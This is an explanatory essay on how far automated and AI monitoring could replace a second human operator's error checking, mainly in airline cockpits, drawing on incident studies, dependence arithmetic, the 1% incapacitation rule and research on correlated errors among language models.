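# How far AI monitoring can replace a second human operator's error detection and cross-checking

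## What a second operator does, and what a machine would have to take over

In many jobs where an error can kill, a second qualified person works with the first. Airliners carry two pilots, ships post a lookout alongside the officer of the watch, and in many breast-screening programmes two radiologists examine every mammogram. The second person catches errors, questions decisions and takes over if the first person fails. Machines already do some of this, such as sounding an alarm when an airliner strays from its altitude or marking suspicious areas on a mammogram. Whether they could replace one of the two people depends on which parts of the second person's work they would have to take over.

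In an ordinary turn, an air traffic controller tells an airliner on autopilot to fly a new heading, such as 270 degrees. The pilot monitoring reads the instruction back over the radio, and the two pilots confirm to each other what they heard. The pilot flying turns a knob to move a marker on the display to 270, and both pilots look at the marker. The pilot flying then selects the autopilot mode that follows the marker, and both look at the small display that shows which mode is active. As the aircraft banks, both watch the instruments to see that it takes up the new heading. This sequence comes from the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), written by a working group from airlines, pilot unions, manufacturers and US agencies.

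The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, assigns control of the aircraft's path to the pilot flying, whether or not the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. One pilot holds each role at any moment, and they can swap by saying so aloud. With the autopilot off, the pilot monitoring turns the heading knob and the pilot flying checks the result, so each pilot checks the other. For that reason, the Foundation's working group found the two labels misleading, but it kept them after looking for better ones.

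### The duties of the second pilot

Verifying an action means comparing what a colleague did with what the situation required. The FAA wants both pilots to confirm critical items such as flaps and landing gear, and wants one crew member to program the computers and another to confirm the entries independently. That independence is easy to lose, as an incident report reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation shows. The first officer of an Airbus A320 re-entered the takeoff data after a change of runway and accidentally changed the flap setting from 3 to 1. The captain, with a hand on the flap lever, questioned the setting. The first officer glanced down and confirmed the wrong number, and they took off. The captain later admitted to having "simply watched the data being loaded, thinking that I was verifying it". Verifying it would have meant reading the takeoff data separately and comparing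 it with the entry. Some airlines try to ensure that both pilots check a new entry in the altitude selector by having one point at it and the other say it aloud while pointing at the display.

The second pilot also watches the system as a whole, comparing path, speed and autopilot modes with what they should be, for hours in which almost nothing goes wrong. The FAA acknowledges that people find this hard when errors are rare. A machine has an advantage here because it does not get bored. But the FAA also expects a good monitor to consider that the displays themselves might be wrong and to look for other evidence. A machine cannot do this if it takes its data from the same faulty sensor as the display.

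Questioning a decision is harder than verifying a setting, because the colleague may have a confident answer. *Altitude Deviations* (Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues, 1993), a NASA study of pilots' incident reports, describes a captain who saw 11,000 feet in the altitude window but remembered a restriction at 13,000. The captain asked the first officer, who replied that the clearance was for 11,000. The air was rough, 11,000 was the usual altitude at that point, and the captain did not pursue the question. Neither pilot asked the controller, who could have settled the matter, and the aircraft descended below its permitted altitude. If a colleague does not respond properly, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends intervening in steps, first calling out the deviation, then suggesting a course of action, then taking the controls.

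Apart from checking, much of the pilot monitoring's job is to handle radio calls, checklists and messages to the company so that the pilot flying can attend to the flight path. A pilot flying who must deal with a distraction should first hand over control. *Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations* (Puca and Guglieri, 2024) points out that a lone pilot would be the pilot flying for the entire flight, with nobody to switch roles with. Even a flawless automated checker would leave that pilot to handle the radio calls, checklists and messages while flying.

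A second operator must also notice when a colleague falls ill. Subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot still sits upright but no longer does the job, is harder to see than a collapse. The FAA suggests a test that requires no medical knowledge. The pilot monitoring calls "one dot high", meaning the aircraft is above its glidepath, and expects the pilot flying to answer and correct. If two successive challenges bring no response, the pilot monitoring may announce "I have control, going around", abandon the approach and fly the aircraft.

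A machine could fairly easily run the first half of that procedure, which is to issue a challenge, wait, and issue another. Taking over is harder. A monitor that can only detect a fainting pilot doesn't provide backup, because someone or something must still fly the aircraft, talk to controllers, choose an airport, deal with whatever else has gone wrong, and land.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

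What a checker needs in order to catch an error depends on how the error arose. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, applied a scheme from the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason to pilots' incident reports. In a slip, the intention is right but the execution is wrong, as when the pilot means to dial 270 but dials 280. In a lapse, the pilot leaves out a required action, such as selecting the mode that makes the autopilot follow the heading just set. In a mistake, the intention itself is wrong, as when the pilot mishears the controller, means to fly 280, and dials 280.

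A slip usually has a visible result that differs from what the pilot wanted, so checking the result promptly will often catch it, and the pilot who slipped can do the checking. A lapse produces no event to look at, so catching it takes a checklist, a routine scan, or a machine with a record of what should have happened by now. A mistake has to be checked against something outside the pilot's head, such as the original clearance, a chart, or a colleague who heard the radio call separately. Rechecking the knob will not reveal it, because the knob is set to the number the pilot intended.

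Alexander's results fit this picture. Most of the reported errors were lapses and mistakes, and in most cases an air traffic controller caught them. Routine checks of settings and performance revealed most of the lapses. Few reports concerned slips, apparently because pilots correct them before anything worth reporting happens. Pilots file these reports voluntarily, after an error has got far enough to matter, so a lapse that the other pilot caught within seconds would also rarely appear. The reports therefore probably understate the second pilot's contribution and overstate the controller's.

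### Four kinds of automated monitor

The oldest kind follows a fixed rule. An altitude alerter compares the aircraft's height with a number that a pilot has entered, shows a light as the aircraft approaches that height, and sounds an alarm if it later departs by more than a few hundred feet. Its behaviour is easy to predict and test, but it cannot detect that the number entered is wrong. In the incident that Palmer and colleagues describe, the altitude window already showed 11,000 feet, so the alerter would treat a descent to 11,000 as correct. The wider system is less fragile because it has other checks, each of which compares a different pair of things. The controller listens to the readback, both pilots normally hear the clearance, and a separate computer on the ground monitors for aircraft that leave their assigned altitudes. In this incident, the crew's chance to catch the error came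 from the mismatch between the captain's memory and the altitude window.

More ambitious rule-based assistants, such as the Cockpit Assistant System, date from the 1990s. According to Harris (2023), in *Single-pilot airline operations*, they compared the pilot's inputs with the state of the aircraft and its surroundings and looked for significant differences between actual and expected states. They had limited success, which Harris attributes largely to the computers of the time. Such a system can catch a lapse as well as a slip if its model of the flight includes the step the pilot missed.

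Engineers train learned detectors on many examples, such as mammograms from women who did and did not turn out to have cancer, rather than writing a rule for what counts as an error. The detector gives each new case a score, and someone chooses the score above which it raises an alert. It can pick up patterns that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, but it is much harder to predict how it will behave on cases unlike its training examples.

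Language-model assistants, which use the same technology as chatbots, can process text such as the controller's instruction, the chart and the weather report. One could use these to flag the 11,000 in the altitude window as questionable, and so catch mistakes that an altitude alerter never could. But nobody can list in advance everything such an assistant will flag or miss, and its answers can be fluent and wrong, much like the answer the first officer gave the captain.

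Sensors that monitor the operator use signals such as eye movements or heart rate to estimate whether a person is alert, overloaded or unconscious. Unlike other kinds of monitoring, they do not examine the work. Puca and Guglieri report a growing number of studies that try to link physiological signals to a pilot's mental state. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes monitoring of performance, alertness and incapacitation in its longer-term idea of a "Smart Cockpit". A camera may well detect that a pilot has fallen asleep, but it will not detect that an alert pilot has misheard a clearance.

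### Where the machine stands in relation to the people

The same software can do different jobs depending on where an organisation puts it. One is to serve as an independent second checker. In a screening clinic, the software would read a mammogram without access to the radiologist's opinion, the radiologist would decide before seeing the software's result, and the clinic would have a procedure for settling disagreements. If either saw the other's opinion before deciding, the check would be less independent, like that of the A320 captain who watched the data being entered.

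The machine can instead serve as an aid to the one person who remains. The software marks a suspicious area, or the cockpit assistant suggests a heading, and the person decides. The performance of the pair then matters, and it may be better or worse than the machine's test results suggest, because people check differently when a machine is checking too. If the aid is nearly always right, its user gets little practice at disagreeing with it.

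Alternatively, the machine can determine when a second person is called. Software might send only the mammograms it scores as risky to a second radiologist, or an alertness monitor might wake a resting pilot. In theory, this saves the most labour while giving up the least human judgement. But when the machine misses a problem, the second person isn't called and has no chance to catch it.

### From five people on the flight deck towards one

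Puca and Guglieri trace how airliner crews shrank over decades from five people to three and then two, as better avionics and communications equipment replaced the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer. Alexander describes a pilot who, out of habit, turns round to delegate a task to a flight engineer on an aircraft that has none. Two pilots are now the legal minimum for large commercial aircraft. In Britain, Harris notes, the rule covers public-transport aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms. Each earlier cut removed a specialist but left two pilots to check each other. Cutting the crew to one pilot would remove that check, so Puca and Guglieri argue that replacing the co-pilot involves more than moving tasks to another agent, which is how the flight engineer was replaced.

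Manufacturers have brought two proposals to EASA. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots are on board and both work during takeoff and landing, but one flies alone for all or part of the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies the whole trip. Both are supposed to be as safe as today's two-pilot flights, with new cockpit technology and help from the ground compensating for the absent pilot, but EASA has concluded that this cannot be sufficiently demonstrated for eMCO with current cockpits. Harris expects eMCO on long-haul routes, with ground staff who advise but probably do not control the aircraft. SiPO would suit shorter flights, and people on the ground could take direct control, so at least part of the second pilot's job would move to them rather than to a machine.

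Under eMCO the second pilot is a few metres away, but waking and briefing them adds to the delay. *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework* (Roelen, 2023), a study for EASA, describes what should happen when a problem ends the solo period early. The pilot flying alerts the resting pilot with the aircraft's help and keeps flying while the other's sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, wears off. The resting pilot is then briefed on the state of the aircraft, and the two agree on who does what. In an urgent case they may have to shorten or skip some of these steps, which can leave the second pilot not fully awake or not fully informed.

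Roelen lists the return to two-pilot flying as possible at any time, except when the pilot flying is incapacitated. The concept therefore requires an aircraft that can detect incapacitation, because the pilot who would normally call for help is the one who needs it. A sensor that is merely a convenience in a two-pilot cockpit becomes essential here, since the rest of the response depends on it.

### How to describe what a checker catches

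Three measures recur in tests of both human and machine checkers. Sensitivity is the share of real errors or abnormalities that the checker flags. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that turn out to be real, and is often the most important figure for the person who has to respond to them.

A checker can have high sensitivity and specificity but a low positive predictive value. Suppose pilots make 10,000 entries, of which 10 are wrong, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. It flags 9 of the 10 errors and about 100 of the 9,990 correct entries. Only 9 of some 109 alerts are real, a positive predictive value of about 8 per cent, so a pilot who learns to dismiss the alerts will be right about eleven times out of twelve. If 100 of the entries had been wrong, the same monitor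 would have had a positive predictive value of just under half. Positive predictive value depends on how common errors are as well as on the monitor, so a value from a test full of planted errors does not carry over to a working cockpit, where errors are scarce.

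## The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss 1 per cent of wrong altitude entries. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the wrong entries, or one in 10,000. One checker alone would miss a hundred times as many. This gain is the main argument for a second checker, and it depends on the misses being unrelated.

A pilot's misses and a colleague's misses are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. The rate at which both miss an error is the pilot's miss rate multiplied by the colleague's miss rate on the errors the pilot missed. That second rate is usually higher than the colleague's miss rate on errors in general. In the worst case, the colleague misses every error the pilot missed, and the pair catches no more than the pilot alone.

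Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation, which follows from standard probability theory. If the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

When the correlation ρ between two checkers' misses is 0, the share of errors that both miss is the product of their individual miss rates. In one example, the checkers miss 10 per cent and 5 per cent of errors. Together they miss 0.5 per cent if their misses are independent, and 5 per cent if their misses overlap as much as possible. Because the combined rate can vary tenfold while the individual rates stay the same, testing the checkers separately cannot show how many errors they will miss together.

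### Putting a number on dependence

The best-known method for estimating dependence between people comes from nuclear power. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook describes THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which analysts use to estimate how often plant operators err. The analyst judges how closely two people's actions are linked and picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second person fails when the first has failed, where p is the second person's ordinary failure rate. The table applies these formulas to two checkers who each miss 1 per cent of errors.

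| Dependence | Chance of missing what the other missed | At p = 0.01 | Both miss | Errors missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | about 600 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | about 1,500 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | about 5,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

Even "low" dependence lets through six times as many errors as independence. In the formula for low dependence, one in 20 of the errors that the first checker misses is certain to get past the second, who checks the other 19 as if working independently. The share is one in seven for moderate dependence and one in two for high dependence. When the two checkers have equal miss rates, these shares are also the correlations in the equation above (0.05, 0.14 and 0.5).

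If training cuts each checker's miss rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, their joint miss rate falls a hundredfold when they are independent. Under moderate dependence it falls only about tenfold, because the second checker still misses about one in seven of the errors the first one missed. As the checkers improve, dependence accounts for a larger share of the remaining joint misses.

The levels are rough judgements. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, point out that they do not cover the range of possible dependence consistently. They also distinguish negative dependence, in which one party's failure makes the other's success more likely, so the pair would do better than independence predicts. People hope for roughly this when they pair a human with a machine, since the two have different weaknesses, but whether a particular pair achieves it has to be measured.

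### Why people and machines miss the same errors

Two pilots usually have similar training and fly the same routes, so they expect the same things. In the incident Palmer and colleagues describe, the wrong altitude was plausible because it was the usual one there, and the captain deferred to the first officer's answer.

Deference can also make a check fail even when the second person has carried it out properly. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* (2012), a chapter in the medical manual of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, reprints a report from a pilot who made every required call-out and added warnings that the aircraft was descending through its assigned altitude. The captain reacted so slowly that the aircraft went 400 feet too low on one occasion and 500 on another. The error grew even though, in terms of the equation above, this pilot missed nothing.

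Unlike duplicated machine parts, people also know about each other. A person who knows that a colleague will check the work may check it less carefully, and the colleague may reason the same way. This raises both miss rates and the dependence between them. Suppose two people each miss 1 per cent of errors when working alone. If they relax until each misses 10 per cent, their joint miss rate is 1 per cent even with full independence, so the second person has added nothing. Under moderate dependence, they reach that point when each misses only about 5 per cent. How far real crews relax has to be observed.

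A pilot and a machine monitor may rely on the same faulty sensor, even though they do not share a training captain. They may also rely on the same incorrect stored flight plan, and a monitor that compares the aircraft's path with that plan will not detect the mistake. Suppose that one in 20 of the errors a pilot misses lies in data that the monitor does not check. The pair then has THERP's low dependence at best, however well the monitor catches other errors.

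Engineers can at least trace this kind of dependence by listing the sensors and databases each device uses. It is much harder to predict when a first officer will defer to a captain. But the machine's advantage shrinks if the human starts to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, because the human then also misses the errors the machine misses.

### When AI checks the work of AI

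When one language model drafts a flight plan or a clinical note and another checks it, more errors reach the human if the two models tend to fail on the same cases. Researchers can measure this tendency far more easily in models than in people, because they can give hundreds of models the same thousands of questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Shared errors are the worst kind for a checker because they look like agreement. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. More accurate models may therefore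 be worse at catching one another's errors, even though they make fewer.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which by a standard formula makes the nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Across three sets of questions, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison favors the humans because Kohli took the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make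 would count as correct.

Majority votes have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14 per cent.

Newer models still fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only a little over 2 per cent. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. Still, the result suggests that estimates based on pairs of checkers may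 understate the risk that a whole group will fail together.

Using a checker from a different company helped only a little when Gorbett and Jana's group tested 15 openly available models. Mixing model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When the group read the models' internal states in another way, that share did not fall at all. The less accurate model exposed only about 40 per cent of the better one's errors.

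Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports a somewhat larger benefit. Song had models review 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors, all written by one model. One review by that model in a fresh session and one by a different model together caught 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7 per cent. Some of that gain may reflect a stronger reviewer, since two reviews by the other model did almost as well as the mixed pair. If the mixed pair's misses had been independent, the pair would have caught about 64 per cent. Song's counts imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the two reviewers' misses.

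Tests with planted errors may overstate how well a checker works. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss those that the model it is checking tends to make, so a fair test has to use that model's own errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six small models that answer questions about medical images. When each model checked its own work in a fresh session, it accepted 71 per cent of its wrong answers on average. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the model had produced it itself. Hiding the original answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because it made the same or a compatible error 79 per cent of the time.

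Correlations of 0.25 to 0.4 lie between THERP's moderate and high levels. If two checkers each miss 1 per cent of errors, a correlation of 0.3 would give a joint miss rate of about 0.3 per cent, roughly thirty times the rate if their misses were independent. Most of these experiments used hard questions on which models often failed, so the same correlation may not hold for a routine check of a flap setting. But the results do rule out estimating the risk by multiplying two models' miss rates together.

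### A second checker also adds false alarms

In the earlier example, where one entry in 1,000 was wrong, about 8 per cent of the monitor's alerts were real. Raising its sensitivity from 90 to 99 per cent, while keeping its specificity at 99 per cent, would increase that share only to about 9 per cent, because most alerts would still come from correct entries. Raising the specificity to 99.9 per cent as well would make about half of the alerts real.

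The effect of adding a second monitor depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each has 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity, and their misses and false alarms are independent. If an alert from either one counts, the pair misses only one error in 10,000, but it raises twice as many false alarms as one monitor alone, and only about 5 per cent of its alerts are real. If both must agree, about 91 per cent of alerts are real, but the pair misses 2 per cent of errors, twice as many as one monitor alone.

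Base rates matter most for a device that detects a collapsed pilot, because pilots very rarely collapse. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues put in-flight medical incapacitation at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours in their 2024 study for EASA, *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*. If a sensor checked the pilot once an hour and wrongly reported a healthy pilot as incapacitated once in 10,000 checks, it would raise about 100 false alarms in a million flight hours and, on average, fewer than one true alarm.

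A larger share of the sensor's alarms would be real if it also looked for milder trouble. Rutten and colleagues surveyed European pilots, and the 6,300 usable replies suggest that a pilot notices subtle incapacitation in a colleague about once every 435 flight hours, or some 2,300 times per million hours. Even if the sensor caught only half of these cases, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be real. The survey relied on memory and on volunteers, and a few respondents reported very high rates, so the true figure may well be lower. But it suggests that pilots could come to trust a drowsiness alarm much more easily than a collapse alarm.

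Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system wait for stronger evidence, but its warnings then come later. According to Rutten and colleagues, a system set for high specificity may not be able to report reliably that a pilot is asleep or dead until several minutes have passed. In *Single Pilot Commercial Operations*, a thesis on the technical obstacles to flying airliners with one pilot, Faber (2013) found that setting the threshold for a warning was the hardest part of replacing the second pilot as a backup.

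### The 1 per cent rule

Aviation medicine has long used a calculation that puts a value on the second pilot as a backup. Under the "1% rule", a pilot whose risk of incapacitation exceeds 1 per cent a year may not fly in an airline crew. ICAO seminar slides say one advantage of the rule is that it reduces the influence of "eminent opinion" on medical decisions. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* gives the derivation.

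The rule starts from a target of one fatal accident per 10 million flying hours, a level that some countries were approaching late in the twentieth century. It allots a tenth of that risk to human failure, and a tenth of the human share to medical incapacitation, so incapacitation should cause at most one fatal accident per billion hours. These shares are targets and don't describe how accidents happen, since the same chapter states that most accidents result from human failure of some sort. The calculation also leaves out everything the second pilot does to catch errors.

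To estimate how often an incapacitation leads to a fatal accident, the rule assumes a one-hour flight in which only the first and last three minutes are critical, or 10 per cent of the time. It also assumes that the second pilot fails to take over safely once in 100 times during those six minutes and never during the other 54. One incapacitation in 1,000 (10 × 100) therefore ends in a fatal accident, and the rule allows each pilot one incapacitation per million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, which the rule rounds to 10,000, so that limit becomes 1 per cent a year.

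The figure of one in 100 is based on a British airline's simulator study, published in 1984. Instructors had pilots feign subtle incapacitation more than 1,300 times during routine checks. In the roughly 800 runs where nothing else went wrong, the simulator crashed once in 400. That implies only about two crashes, so the true rate could be as high as one in 110. The pilots could also expect such an event in a check. The rule uses one in 100 to allow for the difference between a simulator and real life. This adjustment seems reasonable, but it rests on judgement.

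Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Refreshing the "1% Rule"*, reviewed the rule's assumptions for the FAA. They lengthened the assumed flight from one hour to two and cut the critical share from 10 per cent to 3. With these values and one failed takeover in 100, a pilot at the 1 per cent limit would cause about 0.35 fatal accidents per billion hours, well below the original target. They consider the weakest assumptions to be the failure rate of takeovers and the idea that a lone pilot can complete the rest of the flight at negligible risk. They suggest repeating the simulator study.

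Real events are too rare to settle the matter. A six-year study of US airline pilots in the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* found medical events on 47 flights, two of which ended in accidents, neither of them fatal. We would expect no fatal accidents among 47 events if the rule is right, but there would quite likely be none even if the true risk were ten times higher. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Incapacitation of a pilot* found 98 cases in the bureau's records from 1975 to 2006, ten of them fatal accidents. All ten involved a single pilot, although most of the 98 cases occurred in airline operations. This suggests that a second pilot helps but doesn't show how much, because heart attacks were the most common cause of the fatal accidents, while airline pilots mostly report stomach trouble.

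### What a machine backup would have to achieve

Greenhaw and Tvaryanas write the calculation in a form that works for any backup:

fatal accidents per hour = N × [A꜀ × P + Aₙ × (1 − P)]

N is the number of incapacitations per hour and P is the critical share of the flight. A꜀ and Aₙ are the chances that an incapacitation in the critical and non-critical parts, respectively, ends in a fatal accident. For a lone pilot with no backup, both are 1. A lone pilot at the 1 per cent limit would then cause one fatal accident per million hours, a thousand times the target. The rule therefore cannot apply to a solo pilot in public transport, according to ICAO's manual.

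For that pilot to meet the target, the machine can fail in no more than one incapacitation in 1,000, averaged over the flight. That limit covers noticing the problem, keeping the aircraft under control, choosing an airport and landing. If these four steps fail independently and equally often, each can fail only about once in 4,000 times. With a detector of 99 per cent sensitivity, the machine would fail in at least one incapacitation in 100, ten times the limit, even if every later step worked perfectly.

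The machine has the least margin for failure in cruise. The rule allocates the entire risk budget to the critical six minutes and assumes that human takeovers never fail in cruise. A machine that matched the human failure rate of one in 100 near the ground could not fail at all during the rest of the flight without exceeding that budget.

The target is easier to meet on long flights. On a ten-hour flight, six critical minutes are 1 per cent of the time and use up only a tenth of the allowance. If the flight uses extended minimum-crew operations, with one pilot alone at the controls for five hours of the cruise, the machine could fail in about one of every 550 incapacitations during those hours and still meet the target. It would only have to keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot took over, but a failure by that pilot would count against the same allowance.

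The requirement would also be looser if the pilots were younger. Rutten and colleagues estimate that sudden and complete incapacitation occurs between 1.1 and 59 times per billion hours in pilots under 45. At the upper figure, a machine could fail one time in 59 and still meet the target. For pilots aged 55 to 64, the upper estimate is about one per million hours, which brings the requirement back to one failure in 1,000. These estimates exclude partial incapacitation, which airlines do not report systematically. Rutten and colleagues conclude that EASA needs a new way of assessing medical risk before it can allow one pilot to fly alone in cruise.

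They also propose that failure to detect incapacitation should occur no more than about once per 100,000 flight hours. How strict this limit is depends on what it counts. If it counts only undetected collapses, an aircraft with no detector would meet it, because collapses are rarer than that. If it includes subtle incapacitation at the rate pilots reported in the survey, the detector can miss no more than about one case in 230. The figure makes most sense as a limit on how often the equipment may break down, in which case the detector's sensitivity needs a separate requirement.

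Dependence also matters for backup, where a machine has an advantage over a person. The 1 per cent rule treats the two pilots' incapacitations as independent, but both pilots breathe the same cabin air, so one failure can incapacitate both. If an aircraft loses cabin pressure above 35,000 feet, a pilot without an oxygen mask has about 15 seconds of useful consciousness, and a pilot asleep in the rest area is equally exposed. Airbus, Dassault and Garmin already make systems that detect the loss of pressure and begin an emergency descent without crew input.

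## How often human cross-checks catch errors in daily work

A machine that replaces a second person should do at least as well as that person does on an ordinary day. For airliners, the most detailed record of ordinary performance is *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010). Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit's spare seat on 60 routine flights and noted every deviation from the airline's written procedures, however small. Three airlines supplied the flights, though one supplied only two.

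Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, ranging from 1 to 38. Dismukes and Berman think that pilots deviated on well under 1 per cent of their opportunities to do so, because each flight offers so many. One airline's checklists, for example, contained 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot could get each of them wrong in several ways.

Only 18 per cent of the deviations were trapped, meaning that someone noticed and corrected them. The other pilot made 63 per cent of these corrections, the pilot who had deviated made 17 per cent, and outsiders such as air traffic controllers made 19 per cent. The other pilot therefore trapped about 11 per cent of all the deviations Berman recorded. The rate varied greatly with the kind of deviation.

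| Kind of deviation | Observed | Trapped | Share trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary procedures (flying, navigating, communicating, planning)** | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| Wrong use of the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Aircraft systems set wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| **Checklists** | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Checklist not started | 13 | 10 | 77% |
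| **Monitoring** | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| Callout late or omitted | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 | 1% |

The other pilot has time to notice a wrong heading because it stays on the display until someone changes it, but a forgotten callout leaves nothing to see and can't be corrected once the moment has passed. The 6 per cent rate for monitoring therefore mostly reflects how rarely crews notice that they have missed one of their own checks. The rates of 52 and 78 per cent are a fairer target for a machine that checks settings, although the 78 per cent rate is based on only 18 cases.

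Crews can also miss the same wrong setting several times. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes an airline with a mixed fleet of Boeing 737s, a few of which required the first officer to switch the pressurisation system to flight mode after engine start. On one flight the first officer omitted this step, perhaps from habit formed on the more common version. The crew then ran two checklists that each covered the panel and missed the error both times. Pilots who have just set a panel, and have found it correct on hundreds of earlier flights, can look at a wrong switch and see the position they expect.

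Other studies give higher rates. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier set of cockpit observations in which crews trapped 36 per cent of errors, and a simulator study in which they detected and managed 63 per cent. The rates differ partly because Berman deliberately recorded trivial deviations. Berman was also the only observer on each flight, so nobody could test how reliable the notes were, and Berman could easily have missed slips that a pilot corrected within a second. The Flight Safety Foundation's working group believed that pilots "undoubtedly" catch the vast majority of errors, but gave no count to support this.

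### Why most of the deviations did no harm

The most common deviation involved a callout that the pilot monitoring should make 1,000 feet before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude. In 137 cases, pilots omitted it or made it only after the altitude alerter had chimed. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed it about a third of the time. The autopilot almost always levelled the aircraft at the right altitude anyway. Some of the omissions were sensible, because a controller may call at that moment and the pilot has to listen.

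Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. About 89 per cent had no visible effect, and 2 per cent led to further errors. The remaining 9 per cent, or between one and two per flight, put the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system.

A skipped check does no harm if the item is already correct. On one flight, a controller cleared the aircraft to descend to 24,000 feet. The first officer set the new altitude correctly, and the captain, distracted by conversation, did not verify it. On another flight, the first officer swapped two digits when entering the heading assigned for departure, and the captain, busy taxiing onto the runway, did not verify the entry. Berman spoke up from the spare seat because the wrong heading could have brought the aircraft into conflict with other traffic.

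The two captains made the same omission, and neither would have learned from it without an observer on board. This lack of feedback makes checking hard to sustain. A pilot who stops verifying altitudes may go months without any sign that something is wrong, although the same pilot would feel the aircraft respond at once to bad handling of the controls.

Some of the failures to speak up were more serious. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstabilised, meaning that the aircraft was too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing. In eight of them, the crew continued below the height at which the airline's rules required them to go around. All eight aircraft were stable before touchdown, but one became stable only at 200 feet and landed too far down the runway. The pilots monitoring often omitted the required warnings, and none of them stated the size of the problem, for example "twenty knots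 fast". Dismukes and Berman recommend that much detail, but the airlines did not require it.

### Unnoticed or unspoken

Monitoring captains caught 27.9 per cent of the deviations made by first officers who were flying, while monitoring first officers caught only 12.1 per cent of those made by captains. First officers may notice fewer errors, or they may mention fewer of the ones they notice. Berman and Dismukes, observing from the spare seat, could not tell which, because a pilot who misses an error and one who decides not to mention it both say nothing.

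In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman review, researchers asked captains and first officers afterwards why they had not challenged an error. The most common reason was that they had seen it and thought it too minor to mention. The next most common was that they had not seen it. When they did challenge an error, first officers tended to hint while captains gave commands. First officers were also less likely to speak up if the error would embarrass the captain.

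These two causes call for different monitoring tools. If pilots fail to notice errors, a better detector would help. If they notice but stay quiet, an automated alert has the advantage of not depending on a pilot's willingness to risk offending the captain. But pilots also stay quiet because constant correction of minor errors makes a cockpit tense and hard to work in. If a monitor announced all 15 deviations on an average flight, nearly nine in ten of them harmless, pilots would soon start to ignore its alerts because of their low positive predictive value.

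Human monitoring also varies from crew to crew and can improve. Pilots on their first flight together made 22.4 deviations on average, against 14.2 for other crews, though only eight flights were first pairings and the difference was borderline statistically significant. In a training programme at US Airways, instructors added subtle failures to simulator sessions, such as an autopilot that did not level off at the selected altitude. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) reports that pilots were likely to miss these failures the first time and sometimes the second, but usually understood how to monitor better by the third session. The airline had not yet measured whether the improvement lasted on real flights. If it does, AI monitoring should be compared with crews that have had this training.

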